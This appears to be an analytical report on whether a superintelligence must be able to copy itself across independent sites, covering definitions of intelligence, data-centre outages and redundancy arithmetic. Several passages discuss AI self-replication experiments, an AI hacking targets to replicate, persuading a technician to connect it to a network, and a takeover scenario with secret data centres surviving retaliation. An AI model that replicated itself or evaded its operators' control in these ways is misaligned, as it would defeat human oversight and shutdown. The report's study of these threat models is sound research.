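# Must a superintelligence be able to self-replicate across independent infrastructure?

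## What do superintelligence, self-replication and independent infrastructure mean?

A superintelligence is usually defined, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Some people hold that an AI system that cannot copy itself onto hardware that fails separately is too fragile to survive, or even to count as a superintelligence. In its strongest form, the argument is that a system in one place has a single point of failure, a component whose loss stops the whole system, and that this component will eventually fail. A system far more able than any human would not leave itself open to this, so an AI that cannot spread across independent sites either will not last or is not a superintelligence. No single author seems to defend the whole argument at length, and it is reconstructed here from points that different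 writers have made separately.

Suppose a system that can plan and reason better than anyone alive runs in a single data centre, and the power goes out. The system stops until somebody restores the power. A second working copy in another city, on another grid, would have carried on.

Ordinary data centres do fail like this. The cloud company Runpod (2026) reported that one of its sites lost power on 4 April. The backup never took over because the generator supplied a voltage outside the battery system's expected range. Mains power returned later that day and the machines began restarting. Power remains the leading cause of serious outages, according to Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026). A power cut usually interrupts a system without destroying it, because the files stay on disk, but recovery then depends on someone being there to restore the system.

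### What a running model consists of

On disk, an AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, that store what it has learned. Anyone with the weights, suitable hardware and supporting software can run the model. The software passes text to the weights and returns the output. To act in the world, the model also needs a program, called a harness or scaffolding, that lets it use tools such as a command line. The model runs on accelerators, which are chips built to do many multiplications in parallel. Accelerators need electricity, cooling, and a network that brings in requests and links the chips to one another. Losing any of these components stops the model but leaves its weights intact.

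Today's AI models are ordinary software, so people can copy their weights to different hardware and run them there. *Mortal Computation* (2023) calls such software "immortal" and contrasts it with computation that is inseparable from its physical medium, as in an organism, whose knowledge dies with its body.

The amount of data to copy is roughly the number of parameters (individual weights) times the bytes each one takes, according to indepth.dev's *GPU memory, precision, and multi-GPU inference*. A trillion parameters at 2 bytes each occupy 2 terabytes, which would take about 27 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Nine billion parameters at 4 bits (half a byte) each occupy 4.5 gigabytes, which would take under four seconds to send over the same connection. Real files are somewhat larger than this estimate. The "4-bit" version in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5-9B-MLX-4bit*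 averages about 5.06 bits per weight, or roughly 5.7 gigabytes in total. The same model occupies 19.3 gigabytes in the form that its developer, Qwen, published.

Running a model is the expensive part. According to Modular's *Calculating GPU memory for serving LLMs*, the weights must stay in the accelerators' own memory while the model answers requests. That memory is scarce. An H100, a common data-centre accelerator, has 80 gigabytes, according to Hugging Face's *Optimizing inference*. The 4.5-gigabyte model fits on a gaming card, but the 2-terabyte model would fill 25 H100s and leave no memory for the computation itself.

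Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, whose weights the company has published, takes far more hardware to run than to store. It has 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format, and when the cloud company Hyperstack (2026) downloaded the weights, they came to 1,560.94 gigabytes, which fits on one 2-terabyte disk. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends running the model on eight accelerators of the newest generation, and NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* guide lists 32 of the older H200 chips for a single working copy. The model uses only 104 billion parameters at each step, which saves computation, but the full set must still be in memory. Hyperstack got it working on 32 H100s, eleven minutes after starting the software, at $64 an hour. That is about $560,000 a year for one copy, based on the vendor's own figures from a single run.

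Nobody knows how large a superintelligence would be, so these sizes are only illustrations. If it were similar in size to the largest present models, it would be hard to find somewhere to run a second copy, even though storing one would be easy.

### Three levels of self-replication

At the lowest level of self-replication, a system copies its files. Any program with permission to read its own weights and write to another disk can do this. The result is a dormant copy, which does nothing unless somebody starts it.

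In software replication, the system goes further by copying its weights and supporting programs to another existing computer and starting a working copy there. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, define success as "a running, separated copy of itself" with the same functionality. In their experiments, a system has to gain access to the target machine, transfer the code and weights, install whatever is missing, start the model, and then start the agent program that takes instructions. They require the same functionality because such a copy could copy itself again. "Separated" means that the copy keeps running even if the original stops. For this reason, they worked mainly with models whose weights are public. If an agent program only sends requests to a model on OpenAI's servers, copying the program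 achieves little, since the original and the copy both stop when OpenAI turns off the server.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) adds the requirement that the system hack its target before it copies anything. The paper also distinguishes capability (whether a system can replicate if it tries) from propensity (whether it tries). This report's question concerns only capability, because it asks what a superintelligence must be *able* to do.

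*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "autonomous replication" in a broader sense that includes earning money, acquiring computing resources, maintaining the copies and adapting to obstacles without human help. This is much harder than starting one copy, but it is still software replication, because people make the machines that the copies run on and supply the electricity.

Physical replication means the system also produces the hardware, power supply and machines that its copies need. Only systems at this level could be what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, which could maintain itself and keep making copies if every human died.

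A model can have many copies without being able to copy itself. If a company installs its model in five data centres, there are five working copies, but the model may have no ability to replicate.

### What makes sites independent

Infrastructure is independent when its sites fail from separate causes. The number of copies therefore doesn't establish independence. Pan and colleagues built their test environment from software containers on one physical server, so a copy could be fully "separated" by their definition and still depend on the same power supply as the original.

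Archivists have thought about this problem for longer than AI researchers because they need data to outlive machines and institutions. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues warn that designers routinely and wrongly assume that copies fail independently. Their examples apply quite directly to AI.

Physical separation is the obvious kind of independence, and people tend to underestimate how much distance it requires. When the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, its work switched correctly to a second centre across a river. But chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching the second centre, and eventually it could not keep running without them.

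Sites that are far apart can still fail together if one company owns them, because one administrator's mistake, one bankruptcy or one court order can stop everything the company runs. Baker and colleagues praise the British Library for arranging its digital archive so that no single administrator can affect more than one copy. Separate companies can also share a site. Anthropic uses several providers, but it rents all the capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX, whose own AI model, Grok, competes with Anthropic's Claude, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* (2026). On 3 September 2026 an outage at a SpaceXAI computing centre in Memphis took Grok down for three and a half hours, and the company apologised to unnamed "compute partners", as Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026)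 reported. Claude had trouble the same morning. The timing is suggestive, but Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) noted that public information had not confirmed a common cause.

ChatGPT also failed for some users that morning. OpenAI identified a routing error and fixed it in about half an hour. A network fault like this can cut users off from a system even while every chip keeps running. Two sites with separate buildings and owners may still depend on the same network provider, or on the same service that translates web addresses. Baker and colleagues suggest running the system in isolation to see what breaks.

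Sites that are far apart can share an electrical grid. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* describes how lights flickered from Washington to Chicago when one data centre disconnected from PJM, a grid that serves 67 million customers in the eastern United States. Flickering is less serious than a blackout, but two sites on that grid are still less independent than the distance between them suggests.

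Losing a shared supply chain causes damage slowly. If one manufacturer makes the chips for every site and then closes, the sites keep running at first but can't replace parts that wear out. Parts from the same batch also tend to wear out at about the same time.

Software also belongs on the list, which complicates the idea that self-replication brings safety. Baker and colleagues point out that systems with the same software are vulnerable to epidemic failure. A perfect copy of an AI system may run in a different place on a separate power supply, but it has the same software and therefore every flaw of the original.

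### Redundancy, restoration and common-cause failure

Redundancy means having more copies or parts than necessary, whoever put them there. For example, an operator might run a model at three sites when one could handle the work. Restoration means replacing copies or parts as they are lost, whether the system or its operators do it. A technician who swaps a failed accelerator and restarts the model is restoring it. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly separate copies, such as a storm that brings down the grid supplying two data centres.

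Baker and colleagues give a rough formula in which all of these appear. Let M be the average time before one copy fails, R the average time to repair it, and r the number of copies. A factor α, between 0 and 1, stands for independence: at 1 the copies fail independently, and the lower it is, the sooner one failure follows another. The average time before every copy is lost together is then

T = M × (αM / R)^(r − 1)

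Say that a copy fails every 1,000 days and takes 10 days to repair. One copy alone lasts 1,000 days on average. Two fully independent copies last 100,000 days, or about 274 years. Lower α to 0.1 and the pair lasts 27 years. At 0.01 the term in brackets equals 1, and extra copies add nothing, however many there are. (The formula is only an approximation and is at the edge of its range here. Baker and colleagues themselves call their treatment of correlation a vast simplification.)

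Repair matters just as much. Without it, the last of ten independent copies with the same failure rate fails after about 8 years on average, and the last of a hundred after about 14. Some parts also take much longer to repair than others. According to 404 Media, getting a new AI data centre running takes a year, and building new energy infrastructure for it takes perhaps a decade.

The claim about fragility sometimes concerns a whole population of systems rather than a single system. A digital civilisation is a large population of AI systems that divide labour and persist as a group while members come and go. For example, thousands of agents might run laboratories, factories and power stations, and the work would continue if any one of them were deleted. Such a group could survive even if no member could copy itself, as long as something else in the group, or somebody outside it, kept producing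 new members.

### Counting as a superintelligence, and surviving as one

The title question combines two questions. The first is whether a system needs self-replication to count as a superintelligence, which depends on which of several rival definitions is used. The second is whether it needs self-replication to survive, which depends on engineering, economics and what other people and systems do. The answers can differ. A very simple computer worm might persist for years, much longer than a system that outthinks everyone on Earth but is gone within a week.

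What survival requires also depends on the time scale. Surviving the next few days mostly requires backup power and a quick restart. Surviving for decades is harder. Baker and colleagues put the typical life of computing hardware at about five years, so a system that lasts thirty years has to move to new machines perhaps six times. To survive indefinitely, it must also outlast the factories that made the machines. At each scale, the difficulty depends greatly on whether people are still around to do the work.

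| How long | With people maintaining things | Without people |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Staff restart the site or switch to a backup | Stored fuel and automatic switching may be enough |
| Decades | Staff replace worn-out hardware and move the weights across | Machines must do the repairs, from a stock of parts |
| Indefinitely | Human industry must go on making chips and power equipment | AI systems must run that industry themselves |

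In the left-hand column, the system may never need to copy itself, because its operators can copy it for as long as they are willing. In the right-hand column, software replication helps only until the existing machines wear out. After that, the system needs new computers to run on, however well it can copy itself.

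## Would a system that cannot copy itself still count as a superintelligence?

A system that cannot copy itself would still count as a superintelligence under the usual definitions. Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted by Wikipedia, is about "cognitive performance" and doesn't mention reproduction, survival or the number of machines the system runs on. It does require breadth, so the chess program Fritz doesn't qualify, because it plays far better than most people but can only play chess.

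Bostrom also describes three forms of superintelligence, which the EA Forum's wiki summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, for example, it would complete a year of study in under nine hours. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much cleverer. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system. All three forms are defined by comparing performance, and the first two are compared with the human mind. Human minds can't copy themselves, so being unable to do so wouldn't put a system behind them.

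In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AI levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", based on what a system can do rather than how it works, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* The research institute Forethought describes superintelligence as AI that far exceeds the best humans "across all domains". This is stricter than Bostrom's "virtually all", since a single gap would disqualify a system. Whether a system's inability to copy itself is such a gap depends on what causes it.

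### Intelligence as a score across environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would work for any machine, superintelligent or not. They surveyed the informal definitions that psychologists and AI researchers had offered and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

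Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head.

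V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 20-bit environment about a millionth. The sum, Υ(π), covers every environment whose rule a computer could in principle calculate. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) informally describes an agent's intelligence as the sum of how well it does across all environments, with simpler ones counting for more.

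In this formula, copying is only one of the many things an environment might reward. An agent that could never copy itself would lose points in environments that reward copying and keep its points everywhere else. The agent is only a mathematical rule, so it has no hardware that could fail. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) recounts that the highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. No real computer could run AIXI exactly, so the most intelligent agent by this measure has no working copies.

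The formula can't settle borderline cases. It sets no threshold for superintelligence, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the formula is unsuitable for scoring real agents directly. But it shows what Legg and Hutter think intelligence consists of, and they discuss reproduction and survival elsewhere in their paper.

Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or the number of offspring measured success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. They also imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Whoever says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds any sensible player has learned to say yes, but the man intends to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still call yes the most intelligent answer,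 given what the player knows. By the same reasoning, a system that a power cut destroys may have been very intelligent until then.

### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) warns against building superintelligence, define intelligence by the work it does, which is prediction and steering. Prediction means anticipating what one will observe, and steering means choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both produce motion. Likewise, anything that predicts and steers well is intelligent, whatever it is made of. A superintelligence in this sense would do both far better than people in nearly every area.

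Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the chess program Stockfish, which steers the board towards checkmate whatever its human opponent tries, "short of turning Stockfish off". They count Stockfish as very good at steering within chess even though it cannot stop anyone from turning it off.

Of the three definitions, though, Yudkowsky and Soares's comes closest to supporting the replication requirement. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that they merge understanding with acting. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and steering also takes actuators (parts that move things) and persistent goals. If so, their definition includes some power over the world as well as thought. A system that keeps getting switched off will steer badly towards any distant goal, so one could argue that steering well includes staying in existence.

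The argument has some force, but it doesn't show a need for copying in particular. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that a system skilled at steering toward outcomes may have any goal. Some goals take only an afternoon to achieve, and a system that needs longer might manage without copies if it has a locked building and a reliable operator.

### Buterin's test

The definition that comes closest to requiring self-replication is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, posted it on X in late December 2024, according to BlockTempo (2025). Under his definition, an AI uploaded into a robot body would be AGI if it could carry on civilisation by itself after every human suddenly disappeared. Buterin admitted that this would be very hard to measure.

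Buterin's definition of AGI doesn't mention copying, but an AI couldn't pass his test for long without replicating physically. As its computers wore out, it would have to make new ones and move onto them. A single robot could hardly run the mines, factories and power stations needed for this, so the AI would also need more bodies, and probably more copies of itself to operate them.

The test considers whether an AI can manage without people, which performance scores leave out. An AI might outperform every engineer in an examination and still depend on people to notice when the cooling fails. In Coinlive's version of the post, Buterin describes AGI as the point at which a tool that constantly relies on human input becomes a self-sufficient life form. He returned to the idea in January 2025, warning that "AI done wrong is making new forms of independent self-replicating intelligent life".

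But passing the test takes more than intelligence. Suppose people vanish from two worlds and leave the same AI in each. The first world has automated factories and a large stock of robots, while the second has a single robot in a field. The AI might carry on civilisation in the first world and break down in the second, even though it knows the same things in both. Ajeya Cotra makes a similar point in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She likens Buterin's definition to her own milestone of self-sufficient AI, but says that hers is not just a matter of capability. AI systems might be able to run the whole industry that sustains them but never do so, because people keep running the power plants themselves.

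Buterin himself doesn't apply the test to superintelligence, which he calls a different matter. He thinks AI is superintelligent once people working with it no longer add anything to its output. He says chess reached this point only within the past decade. A chess program can meet this standard in its own field without being able to copy itself.

If the same standard covers all productive work, people would add nothing to making chips or repairing power lines, and the machines as a whole could presumably maintain themselves. Superintelligence in Buterin's sense would then imply self-sufficiency, but it would still not follow that each system could copy itself.

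Anyone can reserve the word "superintelligence" for self-sustaining life forms, which would make it true by definition that a superintelligence must replicate. We would then need another word for a system in one data centre that outthinks every human being, but we would learn nothing else about that system.

### Ability and opportunity

A better argument for the requirement starts from Bostrom's definition, under which a superintelligence outperforms people in domains that include programming, system administration, engineering and persuasion. Human engineers install AI models on new computers every day. A system better than they are at every skill involved could therefore do it too, so a system that can't do it isn't a superintelligence.

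Most of this is right, but it wrongly assumes that the engineers and the system have the same opportunities. An engineer who installs a model has a second computer, permission to use it and a way to get the files there. Without these, she couldn't install the model either, however skilled she was.

Suppose a system runs on a single machine, with no network connection and no other computer in the room. It answers questions on any subject better than any expert. It can't make a working copy of itself, but the best system administrator in the world couldn't make one either if she were locked in the same room. Then a technician runs a cable to a second computer, and the system can copy itself within the hour. If a superintelligence had to have that ability, the system would have become one when the technician plugged in the cable and would stop being one when he pulled it out, even though nothing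 it knows or can work out would have changed.

We also distinguish between a person's abilities and her means of using them. A concert pianist on a desert island with no piano can still play, in the sense that matters when judging her as a pianist.

A superintelligence far more persuasive than any human might well talk a technician into connecting it to a network, an opportunity that a diagram of its wiring wouldn't show. Its operators could prevent this by giving it no one to persuade. They might accept only mathematical proofs from it, check them with a simple program and delete everything else unread. The system could still be the best mathematician in history, and just as good at every other subject, even though it couldn't talk anyone into helping it copy itself.

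Even with a network connection, a superintelligence might not find other hardware that could run it. Running a single copy of the open model Kimi K3 takes dozens of older accelerators. If a superintelligence needed a machine of which only one existed, it could not get a second working copy by copying its files until somebody built another machine. It could perhaps compress itself into a smaller model, which Cotra mentions as a way for AI systems to fit more copies on the same hardware. But if the smaller model lost much of the original's ability, it would not be a copy with the same functionality.

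Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence would get past such obstacles. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, they argue that it could start by using human computers, robots and laboratories, and build its own infrastructure from there. They point out that people started with nothing on the savannah and built an industrial civilisation. They may be right, but they are predicting what a superintelligence would manage to do in a world full of poorly guarded computers. That prediction could be true without the ability to copy itself being part of what "superintelligence" means.

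### Failing with every opportunity

The case is different if the system has every opportunity and still fails. Suppose its operators let it read its weights, give it the manuals and an identical blank computer, and ask it to start a second copy within a week. If it doesn't, that would be evidence against calling it a superintelligence, but the strength of the evidence would depend on why it failed.

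One test is to ask the system to install a different model of the same size. If it can't do that either, it is worse than an ordinary engineer at a routine task. That would disqualify it under Forethought's definition, which uses "all", while Bostrom's "virtually all" allows for an odd weakness. But the weakness would probably not be isolated, because installing a model involves reading documentation, diagnosing errors and trying again when something breaks, and a system that can't do those things will struggle with many other tasks.

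If a system installs another model without trouble and fails only when installing its own, it clearly has the skill. Its developers may have trained it to refuse, or a hidden program may be blocking the transfer, so that it never had the opportunity its operators thought they had given it. Neither explanation shows a gap in its intelligence.

A human brain couldn't copy itself even with perfect skill and complete access, because its knowledge is tied to the body. Bostrom counts improving biological brains among the possible paths to superintelligence, and Legg and Hutter insist that a definition of intelligence shouldn't depend on whether the hardware is silicon or neurons. If an improved brain outthought everyone in every subject, it would be strange to say it wasn't superintelligent just because it couldn't copy itself.

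### The comparison with people

No scientist can build a human body or run a power grid alone. Most would go hungry quite quickly if farmers and lorry drivers stopped work, but we don't usually consider scientists less intelligent because of these limits.

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that agricultural output would fall by 100% if all the people stopped working, because the tractors would sit idle. It would probably fall by well over 90% if the people stayed and the machines disappeared. These figures measure dependence rather than intelligence, since a farmer who loses her tractor produces far less but is no less intelligent.

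Someone who holds the strong claim might answer that we should expect more of a superintelligence than of human scientists. We should expect more knowledge and better judgement, but running a power grid also takes vehicles, spare parts and thousands of workers. The fair comparison is with a human engineer who can also only send messages to the people on site. If the system's advice keeps the grid running better than hers does, it is a better engineer than she is, even though neither could replace a transformer.

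The comparison also shows that people are self-sufficient only as a group. Humanity as a whole feeds itself, generates its own electricity and replaces its members, but no individual does all of that, and nobody reproduces alone.

### Members of a digital civilisation

The same is true of an ant colony. In most species a queen lays nearly all the eggs. The workers find the food, dig the nest and raise the young, and they are full members of the colony even though they rarely or never reproduce. Workers die all the time, but the colony often lasts many years longer than any of them.

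A digital civilisation could work in the same way, with one program that starts new agents whenever the number drops. That program wouldn't need to be intelligent, since data centres already use fairly simple software to restart programs that have stopped. The agents could together meet Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence if their combined performance were high enough.

A collective superintelligence wouldn't have to replace its own members. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a small civilisation's worth of AI minds exists as soon as a company puts a new model into its data centres and starts enough copies to meet demand. They guess that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at once in August 2025, though they add that the copies weren't all working together and so were a large population but not yet a civilisation. OpenAI had started every copy and could have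 replaced any that stopped. If such a population learned to work together at a superhuman level, it would be a collective superintelligence for as long as it ran, no matter who replaced its members.

Persisting is harder, because something has to keep replacing the members. If only one component can do it, the whole group depends on that component, as many ant colonies depend on their queen. Replacing members also doesn't spread the group to new places. A colony can replace every worker and still live in a single nest that one flood could destroy. It gets a second nest only when young queens leave and found colonies elsewhere. For a digital civilisation, spreading means starting a working population at another site, and again the group or its operators must be able to do this, but the individual agents needn't be.

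K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, goes further and does without a central agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes superintelligence as a large set of AI services, each of which does one kind of task, such as translating a text, designing a machine part or checking someone else's design. One service develops new services, so the set can grow to cover almost any task people want done. Together the services could be superintelligent, although none of them has to be a general intelligence with long-term goals of its own.

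It is hard to say what "copying itself" would mean for such a set of services. A translation service doesn't install copies of itself. If demand doubles, the provider starts more copies, perhaps using another service that handles installation. That service could presumably install the whole set somewhere else, itself included, if somebody asked it to. The provider could also leave out the installation service and have human staff do the installing, and the remaining services would translate and design just as well.

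## Does running in one place make an AI system fragile?

Running in one place does make an AI system fragile, because one event can end it. It takes more to show that the system must be able to copy itself. The argument for that has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every site fails eventually.
2. A system that runs at only one site ends when that site fails.
3. Copies at independent sites survive a failure at any one of them.
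4. So a system can last only if it can replicate itself.

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, the futurist Alexey Turchin asks what an AI would need to kill everyone and still run the world afterwards. If it depended on a few data centres, he says, it would be open to "airstrikes, sabotage, kill-switch codes, and power outages". It would also need constant electricity, which people can live without, so they could attack the AI by destroying the grid. Turchin concludes that such an AI would need infrastructure that runs without people, such as microscopic self-replicating machines or a large force of robots with secret data centres that could survive retaliation.

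Turchin's argument is about an AI at war with humanity, so it applies less well to other AI systems. In a war, people would deliberately cause most of the dangers he lists, and nobody would repair the damage. An AI system whose owners want to keep it has fewer enemies and has staff to maintain it, although its sites can still fail.

### How sites fail

Most failures last for hours. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest company that rents out computing over the internet, publishes a report after each major disruption and lists 18 between April 2011 and October 2025. At least 11 were in its eastern United States region. Control Plane, a vendor that tracks outages, counted 18 across AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare between January and 10 November 2026, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). The two counts probably use different thresholds, so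 they don't show that outages have become more common.

A very small fault can cause a long outage. In July 2026 the voltage supplied to a data centre in the Netherlands dropped for three milliseconds, and Google Cloud (2026) reported that some of its services there were interrupted for almost 15 hours. In October a fault in an underground cable cut the main power to one of its London sites. Google Cloud explained afterwards that a badly configured controller never sent the site's generators the signal to start, so the machines ran on batteries until the batteries were empty. Services had problems for about six hours, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Runpod's backup power had failed to take over in much the same way in April.

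A site can also fail while its power and buildings are fine. AWS's services in northern Virginia were disrupted for about fourteen and a half hours, starting on the night of 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the disruption to the records that other computers use to find DynamoDB, a database on which many of the company's own services depend. One program writes plans for updating these records. Three identical programs, each in a different group of data centres, carry out the plans, so the work continues if one stops.

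That night one of the three programs was running unusually slowly. A second program applied a newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow program then overwrote the newer plan with its own outdated one, which the second program deleted. This left the record empty, so nothing could find the database. The automatic system couldn't correct this, so engineers had to do it by hand.

Permanent losses are rarer. The clearest recent case came in early March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that drones directly hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, Reuters called the strike in the Emirates the first known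 case of military action disrupting a data centre run by a major American technology company.

The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and in some places the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. In April a second group of data centres in Bahrain failed and the whole region went offline. Six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three groups of data centres in the Emirates (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026).

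A fire at a South Korean government data centre in September 2025 destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. A week later, only 110 of the 647 were working again. One of the destroyed systems was a shared drive holding 858 terabytes of officials' files. It had no backup, and a ministry official said it was completely lost, according to The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*.

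An attack on an AI data centre might cost very little. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Harris and Harris describe touring a data centre in November 2024 with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One operator told them that somebody with the right parts could destroy a key component for under $20,000. When they asked the site's head of security how long it would take to get back online, he answered, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris estimate that $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for more than six months.

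The estimate comes from a few people's professional judgement, not a test, and outsiders can't check it because Harris and Harris redacted the method. They also wanted to persuade the American government to spend more on security. They say that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack. Their point about supplies is easier to compare with other evidence. Many critical parts are on back-order for several years, and Chinese manufacturers make a large share of them. A site that loses such a part may not be able to replace it quickly, even if it has the money.

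Each site will very probably have an outage within a few years, but it might run for its whole working life without being permanently lost. The record above doesn't give a yearly rate for permanent losses. Over decades, some risk of war, fire or closure is hard to avoid, and if that risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, the site will eventually be lost.

### What survived

An outage doesn't usually end a system that runs at one site, because its weights are still on disk. The system can survive even the destruction of the building if its weights are backed up elsewhere. Of the 96 systems that burned in South Korea, 95 had backups. The other was a drive hundreds of times larger than any published model. The weights of Kimi K3, for example, would take up less than a five-hundredth of the space.

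Moving work to distant data centres protected AWS customers in the Gulf. After the first strike, AWS advised its customers to move their work to other regions, and most had left Bahrain before the second group of data centres failed in April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. A customer with copies in two groups of data centres in Bahrain could lose both copies. AWS said the damage exceeded what its regional services are designed to withstand. The Emirates are now considering splitting a large AI data-centre project between several sites and putting parts of it underground.

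The copies at distant sites survived, as expected from the argument, but people had put them there. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* quotes AWS as saying that customers in the Emirates mostly resumed operations "by restoring backups or copying data that remained accessible". An AI model belonging to one of those customers could have survived the war without being able to copy itself.

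### Copies that fail together

Distance doesn't protect a system from a flaw that all its copies share. Google releases new software one region at a time, to catch faults before they reach every region. In 2025 it released a program this way and nothing went wrong, because the faulty part ran only when it received a certain kind of policy change. On 12 June such a change arrived with some fields left blank. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the program crashed repeatedly in every region, according to the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes. Each region ran its own copy of the program on its own copy of the data, but every copy of the program had the same flaw and received the same blank fields.

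Spare capacity can even spread a failure. In November 2026, a hidden defect hit more than 80% of the servers that direct traffic for Microsoft's email and related services. As servers failed, their traffic moved to the working ones and overloaded them too. The barriers meant to contain the problem failed, and email was down worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

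Hardware can also have shared flaws. Harris and Harris give the example of a small controller chip on a server's main board that monitors temperature and power, even when the server is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of these chips. If an attacker found a way to control them, servers on different continents and with different owners could fail on the same day. Harris and Harris don't report any such attack, but one would defeat most ordinary attempts to spread copies across locations.

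### How much extra sites help

A calculation with illustrative figures shows how these effects compare. Suppose each site has a 10% chance of permanent loss each year. This is probably far too high for a well-run data centre in peacetime, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

A system at one site has a 90% chance of surviving each year. Its chance of surviving ten years is 0.9^10, or 35%.

With three independent sites and no repairs, the system ends only if all three fail. Each site has about a 65% chance of failing within the ten years. The chance that all three fail is the cube of that, or about 28%, so the system has about a 72% chance of surviving.

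Now suppose somebody replaces any lost copies at the end of each year, so every year begins with three. The system ends only if all three sites fail in the same year, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Its chance of surviving ten years is 0.999^10, or 99%.

If there is also a 1% yearly chance of a common-cause failure that destroys all the copies at once, the chance of surviving a year is 0.999 × 0.99, and the chance of surviving ten years falls to about 89.5%. A fourth site raises the ten-year figure only to 90.3%, and no number of sites can raise it above 0.99^10, or 90.4%, which is the chance of avoiding a common-cause failure for ten years. Halving the yearly risk of that failure while keeping three sites would help much more, raising the ten-year figure to about 94%.

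| Arrangement | Survives 10 years | Survives 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 35% | 0.5% |
| Three sites, no restoration | 72% | 1.5% |
| Three sites, restored each year | 99% | 95% |
| The same, with a 1% yearly common-cause failure | 89.5% | 57.5% |
| Any number of sites, with a 1% yearly common-cause failure | at most 90.4% | at most 60.5% |

Restoration matters more as time goes on. A system with ten sites and no restoration has only a 5% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 95% for one with three sites and restoration. The extra sites mostly give somebody time to replace what has failed.

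A single site with a 1% yearly risk of loss would have the same 60.5% chance of lasting fifty years as in the bottom row of the table. So if the shared risk is 1% a year, a system with copies all over the world lasts no longer on average than one copy in a very well-protected building.

If every copy of a system faces the same constant risk of being destroyed by a single event, that event is certain to happen eventually, however small the risk is. The system has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risk keeps falling. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the chance that the event never happens is about 82%. A superintelligence might be good at finding and removing weaknesses that its copies share, and this would help it more than adding identical copies.

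### When copies make copies

The calculation so far uses a fixed number of sites, which suits an operator who keeps three copies running. If a system can copy itself, that number may grow. The standard mathematics for this is the birth-death model, which biologists use for populations of animals or cells. Each copy produces new copies at an average rate b and disappears at an average rate d. If b is 5 per year and d is 4 per year, each copy produces new ones at an average rate of five a year while it exists, and lasts three months on average.

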